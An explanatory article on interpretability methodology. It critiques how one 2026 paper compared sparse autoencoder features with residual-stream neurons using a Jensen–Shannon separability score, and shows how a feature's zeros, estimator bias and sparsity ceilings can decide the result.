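# Statistical pitfalls in comparing activation distributions of sparse autoencoder features and neurons

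## What is compared when sparse features are set against neurons?

In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain what a trained neural network does from its internal activity. When a language model processes text, each layer turns every token (a word or part of a word) into an activation vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Interpreting one coordinate means finding out what in the text makes it large or small. A neuron is one coordinate of the model's activation vector. A sparse autoencoder feature is one coordinate of a much longer vector, nearly all zeros, that a second network, the autoencoder, computes from the model's vector. The word "unit" refers to either a neuron or a feature.

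Many researchers think features are easier to interpret than neurons. One way to test this is to take texts labelled by concept, such as news articles sorted by topic, and score each feature and neuron by how much its activation distribution differs between topics. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider et al., 2026) compares features with neurons in this way. The two sets of scores may not be comparable, however, because features are zero on most inputs and neurons rarely are.

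### Neurons and polysemanticity

Researchers turned to features because single neurons proved hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Units like these, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic, while units that respond to one thing are called monosemantic.

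The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Bricken and colleagues add that polysemanticity can reduce the loss even without superposition. Their toy case has four equally likely situations, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two situations, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the polysemantic neuron.

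"Neuron" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean one output of the simple nonlinear function that a transformer's MLP layer applies to each coordinate separately. It can also mean one coordinate of the residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its result. Bricken and colleagues worked with MLP neurons, and Fereidouni and colleagues worked with residual-stream neurons.

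There is less reason to expect a residual-stream coordinate to have a meaning of its own. Every layer reads from the stream and writes to it through a full linear map, so rotating the whole space and adjusting the maps to match would give the same model with different coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried this on a model whose normalisation step they had modified to be unaffected by rotation, and its loss barely changed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, reports that the residual streams of small, independently trained transformers differ by approximately a random rotation. In practice, though, the coordinates are not wholly arbitrary. In a typical layer of a model with 1,280 residual-stream coordinates, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 that reached extreme values, and they suspect that the training algorithm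 is the cause.

### Sparse autoencoders and the lump at zero

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a longer vector f with few non-zero entries, and to rebuild x from it. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, give the basic form:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction x̂, plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the entries of f. The penalty pushes most entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues trained such networks, with 512 to 131,072 features each, on 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 MLP neurons.

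Later designs produce the zeros differently. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero, so whether a feature fires depends on the values of the other entries. A JumpReLU SAE, the kind Fereidouni and colleagues examined, gives each feature a threshold θ. The formula in *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) implies that an entry above θ passes unchanged and any other entry becomes zero, so a feature's value is either 0 or greater than θ.

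L0 and firing rate both measure sparsity. L0 is the average number of non-zero features per input, and a unit's firing rate is the share of inputs on which its activation is above zero. The firing rates of all features in an SAE add up to L0, so the average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of features. The two SAEs in the main results of Fereidouni and colleagues have 16,384 features with an L0 of 116 and 65,536 features with an L0 of 93, so their average firing rates are 0.7% and 0.14%. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports fewer than 300 active features per token in SAEs of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, so the average firing rate is below 0.03% in the smallest and below 0.001% in the largest.

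Statisticians call a distribution of this shape zero-inflated. *Convergence of the groups posterior distribution in latent or stochastic block models* (2012) defines it as a mixture of a point mass at zero with another distribution. For a feature with firing rate r, the activation is exactly 0 with probability 1 − r and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution of positive values. Ecological surveys and single-cell genetics produce similar data, with more zeros than a Gaussian can account for.

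A residual-stream neuron has no such lump, because no step sets its negative values to zero. Its value is a sum of many contributions. If concepts lie in more or less random directions, each one adds a little to every coordinate, and a sum of many small varying terms tends towards a bell curve. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) tested for this shape in the language model Llama-3.2-3B. For each neuron and concept, they compared the cumulative distribution of the activations with that of a normal distribution, and counted a largest gap of up to 0.1 as a pass. About 91% of neurons passed on DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia texts, and more than 99% on four other datasets. The tails are somewhat heavier than normal, with an average kurtosis (a measure of tail weight that is 3 for a normal distribution) of 3.2 to 4.0.

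A typical SAE feature could not pass that check. A continuous curve must differ from a cumulative distribution by at least half the height of any jump in that distribution, so any unit that is zero on more than a fifth of the inputs fails.

MLP neurons fall in between. The model Bricken and colleagues studied used ReLU in its MLP layer, so its neurons could also be exactly zero. Many other models, including GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, use smooth functions whose outputs are close to zero over a wide range of inputs but almost never exactly zero. The contrast between zero-inflated and dense units is therefore clearest when the neurons come from the residual stream.

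### Entropy and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

To measure how far a unit's distributions differ between concepts, one needs a measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

A certain outcome has entropy 0, a fair coin 1 bit, and four equally likely outcomes 2 bits.

Suppose there are k concepts, and let Pᵢ be the concept-conditional distribution for concept i, that is, the distribution of the unit's activation over the inputs with that label. Let M be the plain average of the k distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

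JSD = H(M) − (1/k) Σ H(Pᵢ)

If all the Pᵢ are the same, M equals each of them and the JSD is 0. The more they differ, the more spread out M is compared with its parts.

DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) point out in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* that for two distributions, the JSD is the mutual information between a draw and the label of the distribution it came from. The same holds for k equally weighted concepts. If we pick a concept C at random, each with probability 1/k, and then a random text with that label, its activation X has distribution M, so H(X) = H(M). Given that C is concept i, X has distribution Pᵢ, so the average uncertainty about X once C is known is H(X|C) = (1/k) Σ H(Pᵢ). The mutual information between X and C is by definition H(X) − H(X|C), which equals the JSD.

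Mutual information is symmetric, so one can also write

JSD = H(C) − H(C|X) = log₂ k − H(C|X)

The JSD is thus the average amount by which seeing one activation reduces uncertainty about a text's concept. With k concepts, it is at most log₂ k bits (2 bits for four concepts), and it reaches this maximum only if the activation always identifies the concept.

This second form is useful for features because H(C|X) involves only the probabilities of the concepts given the activation, which are well defined even if X has a lump at zero. The textbook entropy formula for continuous variables integrates over a probability density, and a zero-inflated distribution has no density at zero. Because the JSD here weights the concepts equally, it describes a rebalanced collection in which every concept is equally frequent, even if one is far more common in the data.

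### Two different comparisons

Researchers can compare the activation distributions of features and neurons in two ways. They can score how much each unit's distribution changes from concept to concept, then compare the features' scores with the neurons'. They can also directly measure the distance between a feature's distribution and a neuron's.

The direct version is easy to compute but measures almost nothing about interpretability. Suppose a feature fires 1% of the time, and its non-zero values have exactly the same distribution as the values of a neuron that is never zero. If we draw a value from one of the two units, chosen with equal probability, a zero must have come from the feature. The average of the two distributions has probability 0.495 at zero, so the JSD is h(0.495) − ½h(0.01), where h(q) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q. This is 0.96 bits out of a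 possible 1. Differences in the non-zero values could add at most the remaining 0.04 bits. The calculation also uses no concept labels, so a feature that fired on a random 1% of texts would be just as far from the neuron as one that fired only on a single topic.

Comparing scores makes more sense, because each score is defined in terms of the concepts. Zeros still affect the scores, since each of a feature's concept-conditional distributions has its own spike at zero, but they matter only to the extent that the size of the spike differs between concepts.

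### True values and estimates

The JSD of a unit is a property of its activation distributions over all texts of the relevant kinds. Researchers don't have those distributions, so they estimate the JSD from a sample. The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, puts the observed frequencies into the JSD formula as if they were the true probabilities.

An estimator's bias is the difference between its average over many repeated samples and the true value. Its variance measures how much it scatters around that average from one sample to the next. For example, the true entropy of a fair coin is 1 bit. With only two tosses, the plug-in estimate is 0 bits if they agree and 1 bit if they differ. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits, the bias is −0.5 bits, and the variance is 0.25. DeDeo and colleagues note that the plug-in estimator tends to underestimate entropy,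 and does so badly in small samples.

The plug-in estimate of the JSD, by contrast, is usually too high. For example, if a unit fires on half of all texts regardless of concept, the true JSD between two concepts is 0. With one text sampled from each concept, the unit fires on exactly one of the two texts half the time, which gives an estimate of 1 bit. Otherwise the estimate is 0, so the average is 0.5 bits. This bias arises because the JSD is the entropy of the concepts' averaged distribution minus the average of their separate entropies, and the separate entropies are underestimated more because each is based on fewer texts.

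Bias is a greater danger here than variance. A layer's score is an average over thousands of units, and averaging removes much of the variance as long as the units' errors are not strongly correlated, but it does not reduce the bias. If features and neurons had the same bias, it would cancel out of the difference between their scores, but different biases can create a gap even when the two representations separate the concepts equally well.

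### Two units and four classes

An example with four classes of 30,000 texts each illustrates these effects. The training set of AG News, a collection of articles on world affairs, sports, business and science that Fereidouni and colleagues used, has the same number and size of classes. Each unit has one activation per text.

Unit A is sparse, like an SAE feature. It fires on 4% of the texts in one class, say sports, and on none in the other three. This gives 1,200 active samples and 118,800 zeros, an overall firing rate of 1%. Unit B is dense, like a residual-stream neuron. Its activation is Gaussian in every class, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in sports and 0 in the other classes.

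| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Sports texts | zero on 96%, positive on 4% | Gaussian, mean 1 |
| Texts of the other classes | always zero | Gaussian, mean 0 |
| Share of texts above zero | 1% | about 59% |
| Share of texts exactly zero | 99% | none |

Which unit is more interpretable? If A fires, the text is certainly about sports. If A does not fire, the probability that the text is about sports falls only from 25% to 24.2%. B's activation shifts this probability a little for every text. An activation of 1 raises it to about 35%, and an activation of 0 lowers it to about 17%. Someone who looked only at B's strongest activations might take it for a sports detector, since about 680 of the roughly 800 texts on which it exceeds 3 are about sports.

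Bricken and colleagues would call A specific but not sensitive, meaning that the concept is present when A is active, but A is often inactive when the concept is present. They put more weight on specificity because it rules out polysemanticity. Their Arabic script feature shows a milder form of this pattern. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, but the feature does not fire on the common prefix "al-", which activates a different feature. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of detection, which requires a unit to be active on practically the whole concept, so by that definition A does not detect sports.

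The JSD measures how well a unit's activations distinguish the given labels, which is only a proxy for interpretability, and in some cases an odd one. A unit that fired on every sports text and on nothing else would detect one concept perfectly, but its JSD would be 0.81 bits out of 2, because it does not fire on the other three classes and so cannot distinguish them from each other. A unit whose activations fell into four separate bands, one per class, would get the full 2 bits. Fereidouni and colleagues are willing to count such a unit as monosemantic in behaviour, but under the older definition, which requires a unit to respond to only one thing, it is as polysemantic as a unit can be with four classes.

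A unit can also separate the labels without representing any of them. Unit A would get the same score whether it responded to cricket or to the way one news agency prints match results. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that finding a unit for a concept and finding a concept for a unit are different tasks whose answers need not agree. In their example, one of the units active on every picture of a tiger is also active on every picture of a car. They treat polysemanticity as relative to human vocabulary, because the set of inputs that activate a unit is itself a concept, even if no one has a word for it.

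Separation also does not establish how the model uses a unit. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove that statistics of how activations vary with an output do not in general determine the effect of changing those activations. For example, when Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", setting the feature that ranked first on such a statistic to zero hardly altered the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature that ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the fact, but their broader tests gave similar results. When removing a single feature had some effect, a linear fit to the observed activations predicted the direction correctly in only 17 to 35% of cases, compared with 91 to 97% for predictions from the model's gradients. A separability score has the same limit because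 it also uses only observed activations and labels.

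## How has the comparison been made, and what did it find?

Fereidouni and colleagues describe their work as the first systematic comparison of the activation distributions of features and neurons. They posted it in August 2025 and published it in March 2026 in the Findings volume of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They tested two language models on five labelled datasets, and features scored higher than neurons every time.

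### Models and autoencoders

The main model is Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer. For each layer and width (number of features), they trained several SAEs with different sparsity penalties, so SAEs of the same width differ in L0. Fereidouni and colleagues used two SAEs with 16,384 features (L0 of 116 and 285) and two with 65,536 (L0 of 93 and 197).

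Lieberum and colleagues measured these L0 values on 2,048 passages of general text, each 1,024 tokens long and drawn from the same kind of text as the SAEs' training data. News articles or single nouns may activate more or fewer features, and Fereidouni and colleagues do not report how often features fired on their datasets.

The second model is a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. For this model's SAE, Fereidouni and colleagues cite *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), which describes 256 SAEs with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each, trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, lists a separate set of SAEs for the distilled model. Fereidouni and colleagues do not specify which SAE they used, or its width or L0. If they used a Llama Scope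 SAE, it was trained on a different model from the one they measured.

All scores for Gemma come from the residual stream after the last block. An earlier version of the paper by Fereidouni and colleagues gives the layer as 25, the last layer counting from zero, and Neuronpedia lists the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 under the same layer. The neurons are therefore the 2,304 coordinates of the final residual stream, and the features are the SAE's outputs after thresholding.

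At this point the activation vector is one step away from the model's prediction of the next token. In their concept-removal experiments, the authors had the model label each example and changed activations only at the token corresponding to its answer. They do not state which token's activations they used for the score. If they used the same token, a unit might separate news topics because it helps produce the answer "sports", not because it represents sports in the article. This would affect both kinds of unit.

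### The labelled datasets

Two of the datasets label single words and three label whole texts.

| Dataset | What carries the label | Concepts | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POS (parts of speech) | a word | 4 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| NER (named entities) | a word | 7 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| AG News | a news article | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 |
| Emotions | a short message | 6 | 16,000 | 2,000 |
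| DBpedia | an encyclopedia text | 14 | 100,000 | 25,000 |

The four parts of speech are noun, verb, adjective and adverb. The POS, NER and DBpedia sets are random samples from larger collections. The number of examples per concept varies widely. AG News has 30,000 training articles per topic, while Emotions averages about 2,700 messages per emotion.

### The separability score, step by step

The calculation starts with one unit and k concepts. For each concept i, let fᵢ(x) be the probability density of the unit's activation over the examples with that label. Fereidouni and colleagues compute the JSD of these k densities, divide it by its maximum, log₂ k, and take the square root:

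D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

D therefore lies between 0 and 1. The score of a whole layer or SAE is the plain average of D over its d units:

S = (1/d) Σ Dⱼ

In the earlier example, unit B's mean is one standard deviation higher for sports. Its JSD is about 0.12 bits out of a possible 2, so D = √(0.12/2), or about 0.25.

The score is the square root of the JSD, taken to obtain a proper distance. The root is a distance when the JSD compares two distributions, but here it compares four or fourteen at once, so the score is not a distance between any two of them. The root also stretches the lower end of the scale. A unit with 1% of the possible information scores 0.1, and a unit with 25% scores 0.5. The scores therefore understate relative differences in information, since a unit that scores twice as high as another carries four times as many bits.

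Fereidouni and colleagues make one exception to the formula, setting D to 1 if all of a unit's activations belong to a single concept. If a feature fires only on sports articles and only positive values count as activations, there are no values from which to estimate a density for the other three topics. The formula cannot be applied, so the rule supplies the score. The rule also changes the ranking of units. A feature that fired on every sports article and on nothing else would score 0.64 by the formula with its zeros included, but gets 1 under the rule. A feature that fires on only one article in the whole dataset also gets 1. A residual-stream neuron has a non-zero value on practically every example, so the rule never applies to it.

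### The scores

| Model | Units | L0 | POS | AG News | Emotions | DBpedia | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | neurons | – | 0.343 | 0.366 | 0.322 | 0.405 | 0.308 |
| | 16k features | 116 | 0.539 | 0.650 | 0.431 | 0.621 | 0.581 |
| | 16k features | 285 | 0.425 | 0.567 | 0.389 | 0.543 | 0.511 |
| | 65k features | 93 | 0.600 | 0.709 | 0.446 | 0.680 | 0.621 |
| | 65k features | 197 | 0.549 | 0.626 | 0.407 | 0.644 | 0.537 |
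| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | neurons | – | 0.367 | 0.366 | 0.291 | 0.436 | 0.325 |
| | features | not given | 0.597 | 0.698 | 0.643 | 0.718 | 0.698 |

Features score higher in all 25 comparisons of an SAE with its base model. The gap is smallest on Emotions for the Gemma SAE with an L0 of 285 (0.389 against 0.322) and largest on NER for DeepSeek (0.698 against 0.325).

On AG News, a unit with the neurons' average score of 0.366 would carry 0.27 bits about an article's topic. A unit like B would need a mean about 1.6 standard deviations higher for sports to reach that level. A score of 0.650 corresponds to 0.85 bits and a score of 0.709 to 1.0 bit, half of the 2 bits needed to identify one of four equally likely topics. The average information per unit could be higher than these figures but not lower, because information is proportional to the square of the score, and the average of squares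 is never less than the square of the average.

At equal width, the SAE with the lower L0 scores higher on every dataset, by 0.04 to 0.11. Fereidouni and colleagues conclude that sparsity makes concept distributions more distinct. But the same pattern would appear if the estimator gave higher scores to units that fire less often, and readers can't distinguish the two explanations using the table.

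The authors also conclude that larger SAEs separate concepts better. They base this on the 65k SAE with an L0 of 93, which beats the 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 on all five datasets. But no two of the four SAEs differ only in width. In this pair, the wider SAE is also sparser, and Lieberum and colleagues trained it on 8 billion tokens, compared with 4 billion for the narrower one. The 65k SAE with an L0 of 197 beats the same 16k SAE on POS and DBpedia but loses to it on AG News, Emotions and NER.

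The earlier version of the paper contains some exceptions to both conclusions. It used two sentiment datasets, IMDB and SST-2, instead of POS and NER. On SST-2, the 65k SAE scored 0.219, compared with 0.386 for the 16k SAE and 0.183 for the neurons. Greater sparsity also sometimes lowered the score. Fereidouni and colleagues reported a drop of 18% on SST-2 as L0 fell from 116 to 55, and of 11.5% on IMDB as L0 fell from 48 to 15. When they repeated the analysis one layer earlier, the score again rose with sparsity, with some exceptions. The published version does not include these datasets or this analysis.

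Some scores also changed between versions for the same model, SAEs and datasets:

| Dataset | Units | Earlier version | Published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | neurons | 0.339 | 0.366 |
| | 16k features, L0 116 | 0.649 | 0.650 |
| | 65k features, L0 93 | 0.692 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | neurons | 0.296 | 0.322 |
| | 16k features, L0 116 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| | 65k features, L0 93 | 0.427 | 0.446 |

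The three DBpedia scores stayed the same. The paper does not explain the changes in the other scores. They are small compared with the gap between features and neurons, but they reverse the order of the two SAEs on Emotions, and they affected the neurons more than the 16k features. Some detail of the procedure evidently shifts feature and neuron scores by different amounts.

### Overlap among the most active units

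Before comparing distributions, Fereidouni and colleagues used a simpler measure of polysemanticity. For each concept, they ranked all units by mean activation and kept the top 80. They then divided the number of units that were in every concept's top 80 by the number that were in at least one. If many units are in every top 80, those units are presumably polysemantic.

On POS, the overlap was about 38% for Gemma's neurons and about 18% for the 16k SAE's features. With four lists of 80, an overlap of 38% means between 36 and 57 units appear on all four lists, and 18% means between 18 and 37 do. On DBpedia, nearly 9% of the neurons that appeared on at least one of the fourteen lists appeared on all fourteen. The 65k SAE had less overlap than the 16k SAE on every dataset.

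The paper repeats the analysis with lists of varying length, using a "top-p" criterion that it does not define, with p from 0.6 to 0.9. Each list probably holds the units that together supply a share p of the total activation. The criterion cannot mean the top 60 to 90% of units, because four lists that each contained 90% of the neurons would have at least 60% of them in common, and the reported overlap for neurons on POS is 52%. The order stayed the same for every dataset and every p, with the most overlap for neurons, less for the 16k features and the least for the 65k features. On NER at p = 0.9, for example, the overlaps were 33.9%, 8.1% and 1.0%.

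The comparison is rougher than these numbers make it look. Eighty units are 3.5% of Gemma's neurons but only 0.5% of the 16k features, so chance alone produces more overlap among the neurons. Ranking by mean activation also favours units with a large constant offset. One neuron plotted in the paper takes values between roughly 120 and 240 on all four AG News topics. Such a neuron will rank high for every topic, however much or little its values shift between topics. The paper introduces the separability score because overlap ignores these shifts.

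### What the paper leaves open

The formula does not specify several choices that can change a feature's score. Fereidouni and colleagues link to public source code that may show which choices they made, but the points below are based only on the published text.

The most important unreported detail is whether a feature's zeros count as activations when its densities are estimated. Unit A, which fires on 4% of sports articles and on nothing else, would score either 0.10 or 1 depending on this choice.

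Two details suggest that they left the zeros out. First, the single-concept rule would never apply if zeros counted, because even the most selective feature would then have activations in every class. Second, the paper plots the distributions of twelve features, six for AG News topics and six for parts of speech, on horizontal axes that cover only positive values, with no mark below 10. (The appendix discusses the second set as NER, but the classes in the legend are parts of speech.) A feature that was zero on 99% of examples would have a spike at zero far taller than anything else in the plot. Either they removed the zeros before plotting or they picked features that fire on every example, as a few features in many SAEs nearly do. They do not explain how they chose the features.

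The paper also states that the activations of both neurons and SAE features tend to be approximately Gaussian, citing Haider and colleagues, who tested neurons. If a feature is usually zero, only its positive activations can be approximately Gaussian.

It is also uncertain how they estimated the densities. The paper describes a kernel density estimate for its concept-removal method, which weakens an activation according to how likely it is to have come from the unwanted concept. That method needs the same densities fᵢ as the score, so they may well have used the same estimate for both, though they do not say so explicitly. A kernel density estimate replaces each observed value with a small smooth bump and adds up the bumps. To save computation, they first sort the values for each unit and concept into 2,048 bins of equal width, then place one bump at the centre of each bin, weighted by the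 number of values in it. They do not give the width of the bumps. They also bin each concept's values separately, so the bins for sports and business may not line up, and computing a JSD requires a further step to evaluate all the densities at the same points.

It is also unclear which features enter the average. The concept-removal experiment excluded features that fired on fewer than 10% of a concept's examples, on the grounds that such sparse activations rule out a meaningful intervention. Few features pass that test, because firing rates add up to L0. When L0 is 116, at most 1,160 of the 16,384 features (7%) can fire on at least a tenth of all inputs, and when it is 93, at most 930 of the 65,536 (1.4%) can. The formula for S averages over all d units, which suggests that the score had no such cut-off. If so, the average includes features that never fired on the dataset. If zero activations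 do not count, neither the formula nor the single-concept rule assigns those features a value.

The paper does not specify whether its scores come from the training examples or the test examples. Emotions has about 2,700 training messages per concept and about 330 test messages, so a feature that fires on 0.7% of messages would have about 19 active samples per concept in the training set and about 2 in the test set.

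The score table has no error bars. Fereidouni and colleagues report that they reran some of their concept-removal experiments, including those on AG News, and got identical results. But they had fixed the random seed, so the reruns show that the calculation is repeatable and don't measure how much the results would vary with a different sample of texts.

A shuffled-label control would have addressed many of these doubts. It randomly permutes the concept labels among the examples, which removes any real relation between the units and the labels, and then recomputes the scores. The remaining score is the noise floor, which comes from the estimator alone. The paper reports no such control for neurons or features, so we don't know how much of the 0.366 and 0.650 scores on AG News would remain if the topics were assigned at random.

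## What do the zeros do to the score?

Fereidouni and colleagues do not state whether a feature's zeros count as activations, and unit A's score is either 0.10 or 1 depending on that choice. The difference is easier to understand if we split the JSD of a zero-inflated unit into two parts, one for how often the unit fires and one for how strongly.

### Firing and magnitude

Take k equally weighted concepts. Let rᵢ be the unit's firing rate on texts of concept i, let r̄ be the average of these rates, and let Gᵢ be the distribution of the unit's positive activations on those texts. Let Z be 1 if the unit fires and 0 if it does not.

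The JSD equals the mutual information I(X;C) between the activation X and the concept C. Because X determines Z, we can think of learning X in two steps: first whether the unit fires, then the exact value. The chain rule, which Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*, list among the basic properties of mutual information, gives

I(X;C) = I(Z;C) + I(X;C|Z)

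I(Z;C) is the JSD of k yes-or-no distributions, which equals h(r̄) − (1/k) Σ h(rᵢ). Here h(q) is again the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability q.

I(X;C|Z) is an average over two cases. With probability 1 − r̄ the unit is zero, so its value is already known and there is nothing more to learn. With probability r̄ it fires, and the value may still say something about the concept. Among the firings, however, the concepts are no longer equally common. Concept i has the share wᵢ = rᵢ / (r₁ + … + r_k), so the remaining information is a JSD with these shares as weights:

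JSD_w = H(Σ wᵢGᵢ) − Σ wᵢ H(Gᵢ)

*Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2008) defines the JSD for arbitrary weights in this way and shows that it is still a mutual information. Putting the pieces together,

JSD = [h(r̄) − (1/k) Σ h(rᵢ)] + r̄ · JSD_w(G₁, …, G_k)

The bracket is the firing term, which measures how much we learn about a text's concept from whether the unit fires. The rest is the magnitude term, which measures how much more we learn from the size of the activation. It includes the factor r̄ because the size adds information only on texts where the unit fires.

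The split is exact, and it avoids the entropy of a zero-inflated variable, which Gao and colleagues point out is not well defined. The JSD is still finite. If we replace the spike at zero with a narrow box of width w, the entropy of concept i's distribution contains the term (1 − rᵢ) log₂ w, which goes to minus infinity as w shrinks. The entropy of the averaged distribution contains (1 − r̄) log₂ w. Since r̄ is the average of the rᵢ, these terms cancel in the JSD and leave a finite number.

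Statisticians have long modelled such data in two parts. *A Class of Models for Large Zero-inflated Spatial Data* (2023) reviews models with one random variable for whether a value is zero and another for the size of the positive values. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, similarly gives each feature its own firing probability, and its own mean and standard deviation for the activation when it fires. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) uses the chain rule to extend its tests of estimators to mixtures of discrete and continuous distributions.

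### Units A and B with and without zeros

Unit A fires on 4% of sports texts and on no others, so its four firing rates are 0.04, 0, 0 and 0, and r̄ is 0.01. All its firings belong to sports, so their size cannot reveal anything further and the magnitude term is 0. That leaves

JSD = h(0.01) − h(0.04)/4 = 0.0808 − 0.0606 = 0.020 bits

The separability score is √(0.020/2), or about 0.10.

If we drop the zeros, all of A's remaining activations come from sports, and the single-concept rule sets the score to 1.

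Unit B is never exactly zero, so there is nothing to drop. Its JSD is 0.123 bits and its score is just under 0.25 either way. (This assumes that "dropping zeros" means removing exact zeros. A program that kept only values above zero would also discard about 41% of B's activations.)

So B leads A by 0.25 to 0.10 with the zeros included, but removing them puts A ahead by 1 to 0.25. Neither unit has changed, and these numbers have no sampling error.

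### Information per text and information per firing

With zeros kept, the score reflects how much information one activation gives about a text's topic, averaged over all texts. When A fires, which happens on one text in a hundred, it identifies the topic. This gives 2 bits for that text, which adds 0.0200 bits to the average. The zeros on the other 99 texts together add only 0.0002 bits.

Without the zeros, the score describes only the texts on which the unit fires, which are 1% of the collection for A and all of it for B. Each of the 16,384 features in an SAE would be scored on its own set of texts, while every neuron would be scored on the full collection.

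Neuroscientists face the same choice with place cells, brain cells that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022), in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity*, recorded these cells in mice running along a track and found them active in less than 1% of time bins. A standard measure of how much a cell's activity reveals about the animal's position comes in two versions. The version in bits per spike measures how specific the cell is to certain positions. Multiplying it by the cell's average firing rate gives the version in bits per second, which measures how fast the cell conveys information.

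The formula for bits per spike is Σ Pᵢ (rᵢ/r̄) log₂(rᵢ/r̄), where Pᵢ is the share of time spent at position i. With topics in place of positions, unit A gets ¼ × 4 × log₂ 4 = 2 bits per firing, the maximum for four topics. Multiplying this by unit A's firing rate of 0.01 gives 0.02 bits per text, almost exactly its JSD with zeros kept.

A score computed from positive activations alone doesn't measure information per firing, though it may appear to. The bits-per-spike formula compares firing rates, which this score leaves out. The calculation scales each of the four densities to a total of 1 and averages them with equal weight, so a topic that supplied ten firings counts as much as one that supplied a thousand.

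### When the zeros carry the signal

Suppose unit A also fires on 0.1% of the texts in each of the other classes, with the same distribution of magnitudes as in sports. That adds 90 firings to the 1,200 from sports. When A fires, the text is still about sports with a probability of 93%, and the firing carries 1.5 bits by the bits-per-spike formula. If zeros are kept, the score falls from 0.10 to 0.09. If zeros are dropped, the single-concept rule no longer applies, the four densities are identical, and the score falls from 1 to 0.

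A much better detector might fire on 90% of sports texts and 1% of the others, again with equal magnitudes. Most researchers would label it "sports". Its score is 0.55 with zeros kept but still 0 with zeros dropped, because the topic affects only whether it fires, not how strongly.

In the opposite case, a feature fires on 1% of the texts in every class, but its positive values are one standard deviation higher in sports. Its firing term is 0. Dropping the zeros gives it a score of 0.25, the same as unit B, and keeping them gives it a tenth of that.

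| Unit | Zeros kept | Zeros dropped | Firing rates only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fires on 4% of sports, 0% elsewhere | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A with stray firings: 4% of sports, 0.1% elsewhere | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Good detector: 90% of sports, 1% elsewhere | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Fires on 1% of every class, more strongly in sports | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B: dense, mean one standard deviation higher in sports | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

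The true distributions determine all these scores. Estimates from samples would differ, especially where a class has few firings.

Researchers who study gene activity in single cells have had a similar argument about zeros, which can mean that a gene is off or that the measurement missed it. *Doloris* (2025), a method for predicting how cells respond to interventions, models whether a gene is active separately from how active it is. To justify this, the paper cites several studies that found many of the zeros carry biological information. The case is clearer for SAE features, since a zero is the network's actual output rather than a missed measurement.

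### A ceiling for sparse units

Keeping the zeros also has a drawback, because it limits the scores of units that rarely fire but not those of dense units. Unit A's score of 0.10 is low, but it is the highest possible for a unit that fires on 1% of texts, since a firing can at most identify the topic of the text it occurs on. For a unit that rarely fires, the JSD is at most about r̄ log₂ k, so the separability score is at most about √r̄. With four concepts, the exact ceiling is somewhat higher for units that fire often, but it never exceeds 1.28√r̄.

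The published AG News scores for two SAEs are above this ceiling. The average of the square roots of a set of numbers is never more than the square root of their average, so an SAE's average score on four concepts cannot exceed 1.28 times the square root of its average firing rate. The 16k SAE with an L0 of 116 has an average firing rate of 0.7%, which gives a limit of 0.11, but its published score is 0.650. The 65k SAE with an L0 of 93 has a rate of 0.14% and a limit of 0.05, but its published score is 0.709.

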